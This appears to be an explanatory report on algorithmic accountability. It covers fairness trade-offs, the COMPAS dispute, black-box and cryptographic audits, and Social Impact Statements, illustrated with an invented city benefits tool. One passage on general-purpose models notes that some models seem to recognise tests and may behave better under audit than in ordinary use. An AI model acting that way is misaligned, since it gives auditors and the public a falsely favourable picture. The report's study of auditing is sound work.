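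Small groups make such comparisons much less certain. The 95% interval for group B's false positive rate is about 8% to 12%, which does not overlap with group A's 3% to 6%. In a subgroup with only 40 eligible people, four wrong flags would also give a rate of 10%, but the interval would run from about 1% to 19%. An operator that combines several of the eight characteristics will soon have groups this small. The operator should not conclude that the tool treats these groups fairly just because the comparison shows no clear gap.

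### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova's general result is that a tool with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates if the groups' base rates differ. The base rate, p in the formula, is 10% in group A and 20% in group B. The only exception is a tool that makes no false positives, and this one makes many.

The city therefore has to let at least one rate differ. It can accept the gap in false positives, as it does now. It can keep precision at 60% and lower group B's false positive rate to 4.4%, but the tool would then miss about 147 of the 200 ineligible people in that group instead of 80. Or it can equalise both error rates and let precision differ, which Chouldechova considers the better choice in at least some cases. If better data reduced group B's false positive rate to 4.4%, precision there would rise to 77%. Without better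 data, the city could equalise the error rates by making the tool worse for group A, flagging 90 eligible people there instead of 40, but this would not help anyone in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people with a score of 30%, 30% really are ineligible, in each group.
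- Balance for the positive class: ineligible people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: eligible people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to its base rate. Suppose ineligible people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and eligible people have the same average score, y. With the city's figures, 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1 in group A and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2 in group B. The first equation gives y = (1 − x)/9 and the second gives y = (1 − x)/4. Both are true only when x is 1 and y is 0, so every ineligible person scores 100% and every eligible person scores zero.

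Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version of the theorem, so the problem remains even if an operator settles for near-equality. Replacing the tool with caseworkers doesn't remove it either, because the theorem applies to any method of estimating risk. More accurate prediction helps because it leaves fewer errors to distribute.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, the risk score from Northpointe that American courts use to help predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. They counted any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk and compared the scores with new arrests over two years.

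| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the error rates. Northpointe answered that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups (the precision row). Both were right about their figures. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) describes this as a disagreement about how to measure racial bias, not about the data.

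The formula explains much, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and false negative rate for both groups, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The remainder arose because the same cutoff caught 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates, with precision also equal, would have required a false negative rate of about 70% for black defendants, up from 28%.

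Criminal records do not explain the whole gap either. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

ProPublica's sampling mistake affects the rearrest and precision rows of the table. It cannot affect the false positive rates, because they depend only on people who were not arrested again. Barenstein found that it hardly changed the false negative rates either, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

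A more serious weakness is that rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants counted as "not rearrested" must therefore have reoffended without being caught. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates and error rates are both misleading. The city has the same problem with claims it never investigated.

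### Which equality should the operator seek?

The fairness principle doesn't specify which rate has to be equal. The city could argue that it complies because its precision is equal for both groups, while claimants in group B could argue that it doesn't because the false positive rates differ. The outline slightly favours the claimants, because it requires error rates for each group and gives false positives and false negatives as examples, without mentioning precision. But it sets no limit on how large a gap may be.

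At least two of the Principles' thirteen authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, knew that the choice was difficult. In September 2016, two months before the Principles appeared, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argued in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that measures of fairness rest on unstated assumptions that are often incompatible. The paper by Kleinberg and colleagues came out the same month, and the first version of Chouldechova's paper followed in October.

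Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities people want to base a decision on from the measurements they have. A college may want to admit students with perseverance, but it has only their survey answers. One view, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are close to the truth. The other, "we're all equal", is that groups have similar abilities, so a difference between their measurements must come from something else, such as biased measurement. The researchers show that an operator can guarantee similar treatment for similar people only if the first view is correct. Methods that prevent discrimination between groups rely on the second view.

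In the city's case, someone who holds the first view will accept that group B has twice as many ineligible claimants and that the tool should flag twice as many people there. Someone who holds the second will suspect that the difference comes from untidy job records and past investigations, and will want to correct for it. Investigating a random sample of claims would show whether earlier investigators had looked harder at group B, but not whether the eligibility rules are harder for people with irregular work to follow.

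This debate also arose at the Dagstuhl seminar that produced the Principles. According to *Dagstuhl Reports*, a working group on structural bias repeatedly discussed whether an operator should correct biased data, and whether doing so would introduce another bias. Two of the group's five members, Solon Barocas and Michael Hay, also co-wrote the Principles.

The Principles let context decide which measure to use, and there is a good case for this. Chouldechova notes that flagging equal proportions of each group can suit hiring or college admissions, where the law may require it, but is hard to justify when predicting crime. Raghavan surveyed the responses to the impossibility results and found no agreement on a single measure. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that only calibration bears on fairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman replies that calibration concerns what to believe, while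 fairness concerns what to do, and prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. Both the city's tool and COMPAS would fail a general rule requiring equal false positive rates. On Hellman's measure, the city's tool passes, because the ratio is 1 in both groups, but COMPAS fails, because the ratio is about 1.5 for black defendants and 0.76 for white defendants.

But saying that the right measure depends on context leaves the choice to the operator, who may wait for the results and pick a measure the tool passes. To guard against this, the city can consult claimants and then name its measure and the largest gap it will tolerate, all at the design stage, and can publish the other rates as well. It can record the measure and the gap in the first version of the Social Impact Statement, which the Principles already require at that stage.

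The city could also change what happens after a flag. Raghavan describes proposals to treat a high-risk prediction as a reason to offer support instead of punishment. If the city sent flagged claimants a letter asking for a missing payslip and kept paying them in the meantime, the false positive rates would still be 4.4% and 10%, but an eligible person flagged by mistake would get a letter instead of losing eight weeks' income. This is probably the city's best option, because it helps people in both groups and the city doesn't have to decide which measure is right.

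### Do fairness-aware algorithms help?

The outline says that anyone building an automated decision-making tool "should deploy a fairness-aware data mining algorithm", meaning one adapted to reduce differences between groups. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) sorts such methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some of the city's old case files more weight. In-processing adds a fairness requirement to the goal the model is trained to meet. Post-processing adjusts the model's predictions without changing the model, often to bring false positive and false negative rates closer together. Ensemble methods combine several models or stages, such as one model built for accuracy and another for fairness.

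The operator has to decide what it means by fairness before choosing among these methods. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for them, notes that each type of intervention corresponds to a notion of fairness and that no method works for every application. Following the outline's advice therefore requires a definition of fairness, which the principle leaves open.

Some methods also achieve equality by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for anyone else. Raghavan cites work by Pleiss and colleagues, who found that satisfying two measures can mean doing this even where the measures are compatible. The 50 additional eligible people whom the city would flag in group A are an example.

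Test results can also be unreliable. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for in-processing methods, warns that minor variations in how researchers prepare and split a dataset can significantly affect performance. Researchers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, and *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that this test data is likely to share the biases of the training data. A model can then look fairer than it is, and the paper warns that much earlier work needs to be re-examined.

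However, a correction method can give stable results without reducing the gap in errors between groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined a correction method for a vendor-controlled early-warning system, using 42,138 records. The researchers ran the method 20 times with different random starting points and got almost identical results. But the correction for gender changed no predictions, and the false positive rate remained 56% for women and 41% for men. The correction for residency changed 706 predictions, all for people in the international group, whose false positive rate was still 77% afterwards. An operator could have deployed this method and followed the outline fully without narrowing the gender gap.

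This is only one system, but it is a good reason to measure each group before and after a correction. The city could copy the design of *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), which applied each method 20 times to each of 32 tasks and recorded the selection, true positive and false positive rates separately for the privileged and unprivileged groups. A single fairness score can improve because one group does better or because the other does worse, and separate figures show which. The outline would be sounder if it required operators to test a fairness-aware method and deploy it only if it narrows the gap they chose with trade-offs they can defend.

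### The problem of protected traits

An operator can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. ProPublica could study COMPAS by race because the sheriff's office had recorded it. Many operators have no such records, and the law may prevent them from collecting any. In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants about their race or religion, although mortgage lenders must collect some of this information. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on race, religion and health, but doesn't restrict data on sex or age in the same way.

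The EU's AI Act, as adopted, has an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. A city that bought its tool is a deployer, not a provider, so it could not rely on this exception. The European Commission's proposals of November 2025 would extend the exception to deployers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved the simplification measures in June 2026 while keeping the law's main provisions.

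Using a trait in decisions is harder to defend than using it in tests. If the city set a lower cutoff for group A than for group B, it would treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Raghavan cites research by Corbett-Davies and Goel, who found that legal and moral objections to relying on demographic traits hinder efforts to equalise error rates. The Dagstuhl group on structural bias likewise warned that correcting biased data might have legal consequences. Some pre-processing and in-processing methods need the trait only during training, so the finished tool doesn't use it. This may reduce the legal risk but doesn't eliminate it.

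Ignoring a trait can also be unfair. ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who did not know this would have overestimated the danger of releasing a woman rated high risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

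## What must outsiders be able to check?

So far the city has counted its own errors and chosen its own measure of fairness, so claimants have to trust the results it reports. Under the auditability principle, an operator must let interested third parties "probe, understand, and review" how its system behaves. A university or a claimants' association could then test whether the fraud-check tool treats people as the city says it does.

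### What the operator has to open up

The auditability principle in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* lists detailed documentation, suitable APIs and permissive terms of use. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send inputs to another and receive its outputs, so an auditor could submit thousands of made-up claims to the city's tool without typing each into a form. The outline for the Social Impact Statement adds sample data and a plan for communicating with auditors.

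An auditor who submits a claim to the API and gets back "62" learns almost nothing unless the documentation gives the score at which the city flags a claim. The city should also state which version the public copy is, because a copy last updated in spring can't show how the tool makes decisions in autumn.

Sample data is harder to release. The outline requires it if auditors need it, which they may for machine learning. The city's files contain incomes, rents and addresses. Removing the names would not make the files anonymous, since a few details such as postcode, sex and month of birth can identify someone. Artificial records would protect claimants but not contain the real mistakes that a hand check finds.

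The terms of service must allow "the research community" to run automated public audits. This is narrower than the principle, which covers any interested third party. The principle would cover a claimants' association, for example, but the association may not count as part of the research community, so the city would do better to define permitted testing by what the tester does. The contact plan should tell auditors where to ask what a data field means, where to report a problem, and by what date the city will reply.

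The list sensibly omits source code. *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), argues that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. The Heartbleed security flaw, for example, went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could read. With machine learning, the code shows the learning method but not the rule that the software derived from the data.

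### Public audits and designated auditors

The Principles treat public auditing as the default, but a designated third party does the audit if sensitive information makes that necessary. The operator also has to explain how it will allow audits without opening the system to "unwarranted manipulation".

The city has both problems, because its training data is private and someone planning a fraud could enter a draft claim into the public API, change one answer at a time and submit the version that passes. The city could give access only to registered testers. It could also limit the number of queries or withhold exact scores, but those two measures would weaken honest audits too.

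However, the city doesn't have to keep everything secret. Kroll and colleagues point out that people can manipulate some factors much more easily than others. A claimant can leave a short job off a form but can't easily change the wages an employer reports to the tax office. The city could therefore publish how it uses payroll figures and let only the designated auditor see how it uses the answers on the form.

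The Principles don't specify who chooses the auditor. If the operator does, it will probably also pay the auditor and decide what the auditor sees. The city could reduce this conflict of interest by letting an outside body, such as an ombudsman, choose the auditor, and by publishing the audit's scope and findings.

### A black-box audit, step by step

A black-box audit uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers used this method before it was applied to software. Kroll and colleagues cite a 1991 study in which testers bargained for cars using the same negotiating strategy, and women and minorities got worse prices than white men.

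Suppose a university wants to know whether the city's tool penalises people who have had several short-term jobs. Its researchers write 1,000 fictional claims and make two copies of each, identical except that one lists a single steady job and the other lists three short jobs with the same total income. If the tool always gives the same result for the same claim, any difference between the results for two paired copies must come from the work history.

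The fictional claims have to resemble real ones. The researchers can draw ages, rents and districts in the proportions found among the city's claimants. If they invented only single 25-year-olds, the result would apply only to that group. They also have to remove impossible combinations, such as two full-time jobs with the same hours, or they would be measuring how the tool responds to claims that could not be true.

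They then submit all 2,000 copies and compare the results within each pair. The figures here are invented.

| | Short-jobs copy flagged | Short-jobs copy not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steady-job copy flagged | 90 pairs | 20 pairs |
| Steady-job copy not flagged | 70 pairs | 820 pairs |

The tool flags 16% of the short-jobs copies and 11% of the steady-job copies. The whole difference comes from the 90 pairs with two different results. Let b be the 70 pairs in which the tool flagged only the short-jobs copy, c the 20 in which it flagged only the other, and n the total number of pairs. The 95% interval for the difference is

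(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

which runs from 3.2 to 6.8 percentage points. The researchers can conclude that, for claims like these, a history of short jobs makes a flag more likely. The 20 pairs that went the other way are worth examining too, since the average hides them.

### What such an audit cannot show

This audit can't produce the error rates from the previous section, because a fictional claimant is neither eligible nor ineligible. To calculate error rates, the researchers would need real claims and the results of investigating them, which an API doesn't provide.

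A paired test can also miss discrimination that works through another factor. Suppose the tool ignores country of origin but adds points for living in a district with many immigrants. Changing only the country of origin would never change a result, even if the tool flagged eligible immigrants twice as often as everyone else.

Testing cannot cover every case either. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion possible claims, and trying them all at one query a second would take 34 years. Kroll and colleagues stress that auditors learn little from a black-box audit about untested inputs, even those very close to the tested ones.

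Black-box evaluation also gives little indication of the cause. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2015 study of online advertising, which found that changing a user's stated gender changed how often ads for high-paying jobs appeared, but could not identify the mechanism. Kroll and colleagues call black-box evaluation the least powerful of the available methods, because an analyst who can see the code can choose better tests. For example, an analyst who sees that the code handles all rents below €500 the same way needs only one test for them.

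In a short version of the article from March 2016, Kroll and colleagues do accept that black-box testing can help reveal some kinds of discrimination if testers apply it properly to a broad set of inputs.

### Proving that the rules were followed

Kroll and colleagues propose that operators build systems that can prove their decisions followed a fixed set of rules, even if the rules stay secret. They call this property procedural regularity, which means that the operator chose the rules before knowing whom they would affect and applied the same rules to everyone.

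The method starts with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. One common way to make a commitment is to combine a file x with a long random key k and put both through a hash function H, which turns any file into a short string of characters:

commitment = H(k, x)

Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the operator can't find a different file and key that produce the same string. The operator can publish the string today and reveal the file and key years later, and anyone can then check that they produce that string.

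The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an example from the article, a sales contractor proves that she has paid enough tax without disclosing her prices. The city could combine the two tools as follows:

1. Before the month's claims arrive, it publishes commitment A to its scoring rules.
2. For each claim, it publishes commitment B to the claimant's data and commitment C to the result.
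3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rules in A to the data in B gives the result in C.
4. If a claimant challenges the result, a court can order the city to reveal the rules and the data, and can check them against the commitments.

The proof can cover more than consistency. An operator could prove that a person's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. This checks the same thing as a paired test, but for a real applicant instead of a fictional one.

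The method also works for random choices, such as which claims go into the city's sample. A claimant in that sample may suspect that an official picked her on purpose. Publishing the code wouldn't rule this out, because an official could rerun the draw until her name came up. Kroll and colleagues would have the city calculate the draw from a starting number, or seed, that it can't control. The seed could combine a secret number the city has already committed to, a random number from a trusted outside source and the claimant's identification number. Anyone with the seed could then repeat the draw.

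Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make the rules good. The city's tool could pass all of these proofs while its false positive rate was more than twice as high in group B. A wrong income figure would also pass, since the proof shows only that the city used the figure it had committed to. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. That objection is strong where an operator relies on proofs alone, and it is a good reason to keep examining results.

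Proofs are more useful where disclosing how a tool works would defeat its purpose. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to regulators, who risk making their own algorithms easy to evade when they disclose them to meet transparency rules.

### One author, two approaches

Solon Barocas co-wrote both the Principles and *Accountable Algorithms*. The surviving draft of the article is dated 19 November 2016, the month the Principles appeared, and Kroll and colleagues published the final version in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2017. The March version, which Barocas also co-wrote, had already argued against relying on black-box tests before the Dagstuhl seminar in July.

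In both texts, people are responsible for the systems they choose to build, accountability starts at the design stage, and some information has to stay secret. The main difference is who decides what to check. An API lets outsiders test for a problem the operator never considered, such as the effect of short-term jobs, while a proof lets the operator show that the system has a property somebody specified beforehand. An API is also easier to add to a finished product, whereas Kroll and colleagues want developers to build in their tools from the start.

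An operator can use both, and *Accountable Algorithms* explicitly allows this. In the university's audit, the researchers can't tell whether the tool behind the public API is the one that scores real claims. If the city committed to its rules and proved that both systems followed them, the audit's results would apply to real claimants.

### Do audits change behaviour?

The best-known evidence that they can comes from facial analysis. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The error rates were much higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini sent the companies their results, then published them with Timnit Gebru in 2018, naming the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives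 these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and these made fewer errors. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did about as badly as the other three had at the start. This suggests that being named in public made a difference, but it doesn't prove it. There are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell how fast they were improving without an audit. The first three companies may also have worked hardest on the kind of photographs they expected in the next test. The Principles ask operators to make this kind of outside check possible, and the audit needed only a public API and a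 carefully balanced set of faces.

Since then, auditing has become an industry, partly because the law now requires it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined that act, Britain's Online Safety Act, and the firms likely to do the audits. They warn that traditional auditing firms may reduce ambitious research methods to standard checklists, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines. Both acts require platforms to assess the risks of their algorithms, but neither specifies how.

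Their study is a legal and economic analysis and does not measure what mandatory audits achieve. It does identify an important difference between paid audits and the facial-analysis audits, in which the researchers were independent of the companies, chose the test and named the companies in the published results. An auditing firm that depends on a company for its fee and access has less freedom to choose the test or publish results that name the company, so the 2019 results are weak evidence that paid audits work.

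### When may researchers test a system?

An outsider who tests a website may break its terms of service, which often forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. In June 2016, a month before the Dagstuhl seminar, four academics and a media organisation challenged the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court. One of the academics, Christo Wilson, co-wrote the Principles. He and a colleague planned to use fictitious accounts to test job sites for discrimination, and feared prosecution.

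In March 2020, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely violating a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the act's access provision. In 2021, the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether breaking limits set by contract can ever violate it. The district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. The permissive terms that the Principles recommend would remove most of that risk.

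Auditability is fragile when it depends on the operator's goodwill, as large platforms have shown by closing or restricting tools that researchers relied on. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its API in 2023. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers apply to a national regulator for data that a very large platform or search engine does not publish, if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data. Terzis and colleagues think it is less clear whether the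 right covers a platform's technical infrastructure, which researchers would need to study an algorithm directly.

A separate part of the article covers researchers' access to data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing this access, including through terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically. The Online Safety Act as passed gave researchers in Britain no equivalent right, but in 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to create one.

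Article 40 doesn't cover benefits tools, credit scores or tenant screening, so it would not help the university audit the city. Outsiders may be able to get information about some public systems through freedom-of-information requests. To check most private systems, they still have to get the operator's cooperation or test without it.

### Does the principle suit general-purpose models?

A general-purpose model with a public API is harder to audit than the city's tool, although it seems to meet the principle easily because anyone can query it. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a single pair of inputs proves nothing. Suppose researchers submit a job application under two names, 100 times each, and the model recommends an interview 60 times for one name and 50 times for the other. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, which includes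 zero. With 1,000 runs each and the same rates, it would run from about 6 to 14 points.

A public API also doesn't reveal the training data or the model's internals. The outline requires sample data where an audit needs it, but auditors can learn little from a few thousand documents about a model trained on a large part of the internet. The Principles don't mention access to internals. Such access lets auditors look for the causes of problems as well as the problems themselves, but it also makes the model easier to steal or tamper with. Giving access to a designated auditor under strict security is therefore more realistic than public release.

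Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in a test than in ordinary use, an audit will give too favourable a picture. Volkswagen deliberately programmed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, an example Kroll and colleagues mention. A model might do something similar without anyone intending it, but in both cases an auditor needs evidence from normal use. For a model, this means records of real conversations, with safeguards for users' privacy, and only the provider or deployer has those records.

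A provider could publish a commitment for each version of its model, so that an auditor could later confirm which version the provider had supplied for testing. Proving that a particular answer came from that version is harder. Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and they are likely to be inefficient for a very large model.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

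On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. This sets a deadline for part of an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

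According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who starts on time may therefore have no agreed standard to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

Much less is known about what the auditors will see. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment to hire someone "to monitor model safety", which leaves open whether that person can examine training data, internal test results, unreleased models or records of real use. Access matters because an auditor who can examine only inputs and outputs would have little advantage over a member of the public with an account. The voluntary outside audits of leading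 models publicly known by 2024 had mostly examined inputs and outputs.

Outsiders may not be able to use the government's standards to check AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before their release, and would share the details only with companies that might take part.

In the Principles' terms, the six companies have chosen designated auditors over public auditing. That is defensible for models whose internals would be dangerous to release, but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Interested third parties cannot check anything unless each company also publishes who its auditors are, what they could examine and what they found.

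## What goes into a Social Impact Statement, and who has built on it?

An operator drafts its Social Impact Statement at the design stage, revises it before launch, publishes it when the system goes live, and revises it again afterward. In the city's case, claimants could find the complaints process, the error rates and the terms for auditors in one document.

### How the procedure works

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* gives operators 14 guiding questions and 20 initial steps, grouped under the five principles. At a minimum, the statement has to answer the questions. Operators can use the steps to find the answers and document them in the statement. Under accuracy, for example, one question is how confident the system's decisions are, and a sensitivity analysis would help to answer it.

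This sets a low minimum. The city could answer that question with "fairly confident" and skip the analysis, so it helps to look for the evidence behind each answer. One of the hardest questions, how to allow audits without letting people manipulate the system, has no matching step.

The outline calls for at least three versions of the statement, but it sets no date for the review after launch and doesn't require the operator to repeat it. If the city retrains its tool every spring, a statement from the first year will soon be out of date.

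### A specimen for the benefits tool

This is a shortened statement for the city's fraud-check tool. All the details are invented.

| | Design stage | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The head of benefits is responsible for the tool and can switch it off. | Every letter that stops a payment gives a phone number and promises a review within ten days. | Reviewers missed the deadline in 12 of 70 cases. The city has hired two more. |
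| Explainability | The city will use a points table if it predicts well enough. | Letters list the three factors that added the most points. | Claimants often asked where an income figure came from, so letters now name the source. |
| Accuracy | Old case files cover only claims that someone investigated. The city will also investigate a random sample. | A hand check found mistakes in 5% of records. | Four in ten flagged claimants were eligible. Investigators now confirm incomes in borderline cases before payments stop. |
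| Auditability | Claimants' files are private, so the ombudsman will choose an auditor. | Registered testers can query a copy of the tool. | A university found that a history of short jobs makes a flag more likely. The city is reviewing that factor. |
| Fairness | The false positive rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 3 percentage points. | The gap was 2 points in tests on old cases. | The gap is 5.6 points. The city has not decided what to do. |

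The design version is mostly decisions and promises. The pre-launch version adds test results, and only the last version describes what happened to real claimants. The fairness row changes the most, and the accuracy row helps to explain why. The city measured the 2-point gap on old case files, and it already knew those files covered only claims that someone had investigated.

The outline requires the operator to publish the statement at launch, but doesn't expressly require it to publish the first draft or the later revision. If the city published only the launch version, a claimant in group B would read about a gap of 2 points and not learn that it later grew to 5.6. Outsiders also couldn't check that the city chose its 3-point limit before seeing any results. Publishing all three versions with their dates would solve both problems with little extra work.

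### What the form leaves open

The gap in the specimen is nearly twice the city's own limit, but the city can keep using the tool and still comply with the outline. The Principles don't set a threshold at which an operator must stop, or require the operator to set one. Canada's mandatory assessment for federal departments, by contrast, bases extra duties on a system's risk score.

American states have used a similar statement for legislation. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes racial impact statements, which forecast whether a criminal justice bill would affect minority groups disproportionately. (The *UCLA Law Review* first published the article in 2019, and 2026 is the date of an online copy.) Lawmakers can pass the bill whatever the forecast. Arkansas, Wisconsin and Kentucky have considered requiring lawmakers to explain their decision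 if they pass a bill despite a finding of racial disparity. The city could adopt the same rule and give public reasons for keeping the tool whenever it exceeds its own limit. This would not oblige the city to stop using the tool, but it would make the breach harder to ignore.

The outline doesn't include a reviewer for the statement. The city writes it, decides whether the answers are good enough and publishes it. An auditor may examine the tool, but nobody is assigned to check the statement against the audit.

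The principles don't provide a period for public comment either. Under the fairness principle, the operator talks to people who know the social setting, but it chooses them itself. Everyone else sees the statement at launch, after the city has paid for the tool and trained its staff. Some states allow time for comments after publishing a racial impact statement.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess data processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, and to consult the regulator if they can't reduce that risk. Katyal reports that critics at the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, objected that organisations don't have to publish these assessments and that the procedure includes no review by outside researchers and no public comment. A Social Impact Statement would address the first objection, because it would be public.

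### Katyal's human impact statement

Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, wanted private companies to do more to prevent discrimination, because American legislators were reluctant to act. She discussed the Principles at some length and then proposed a "human impact statement" with three elements.

The company first makes a substantive commitment to accountability and non-discrimination. A company that only promises to follow a procedure can do so and still treat people unfairly. Katyal models the commitment on California environmental law, which refers to the fair treatment of people of all races, cultures and incomes. The fairness principle already contains such a commitment, so Katyal adds less here than on the other two points.

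Katyal also proposes separating the people who build the algorithm from those responsible for compliance. In the specimen, the head of benefits is responsible for the tool but also wants it to save money. Under Katyal's proposal, someone with no stake in the tool's success would check its effects on each group. Katyal bases this on European law's distinction between the controller and the processor of personal data. But that law allows a controller to process data itself, so the strict separation is largely Katyal's own idea.

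The remaining element is an examination of the algorithm and its training data before and after use. Before use, the company works through six criteria:

1. Identify the groups that the system may affect.
2. Identify how uncertainty or statistical error affects different groups.
3. Study whether the decision will harm any of these groups.
4. Look for reasonable alternatives that discriminate less.
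5. Describe each alternative in enough detail for reviewers to compare them.
6. Name the preferred alternative and explain the choice.

In the footnotes, Katyal credits the Principles for only the second criterion. The others come mainly from work on environmental justice and from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal for assessing predictive policing.

The comparison of alternatives is the most useful addition. The Principles' outline includes alternative data sources and simpler models, but it doesn't require an operator to compare two complete designs. With the addition, the city would have to compare stopping payments at once with asking for a payslip first. Katyal accepts that these measures won't be feasible in every case.

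### A trial at a financial institution

The closest documented use of the outline is a Greek questionnaire for judging both an algorithm and the organisation that uses it, presented in *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (Kanellopoulos, 2018). The organisational half repeats the five principles almost word for word, turns many of the guiding questions into things for an evaluator to find out, and cites the Principles as its basis. The technical half follows Diakopoulos's February 2016 article.

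Kanellopoulos, who worked at the Greek company Code4Thought, tried the questionnaire at a large, unnamed financial institution. The institution had an algorithm that sorted users of its web and mobile banking by how comfortable they were with digital technology. Confident users would get advanced functions and the rest would get basic ones.

The institution had full control over the quality and selection of its data, and it had chosen methods that are easier to explain than a neural network. But it had no examples of customers whose digital skills it already knew, so it couldn't tell whether the algorithm had put people in the right group. It had no formal process for users whom the algorithm harmed or frustrated, and nobody was responsible for making sure the algorithm worked as planned.

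The last two findings correspond to the two halves of the responsibility principle, so the questions can reveal real omissions. Kanellopoulos reports that the questions were practical because they made the developers defend their choices. However, the trial covered one institution, the questionnaire's author ran it, and the evidence was the experts' answers. The paper doesn't report whether the institution fixed anything.

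### From a comparison to the Algo.Rules

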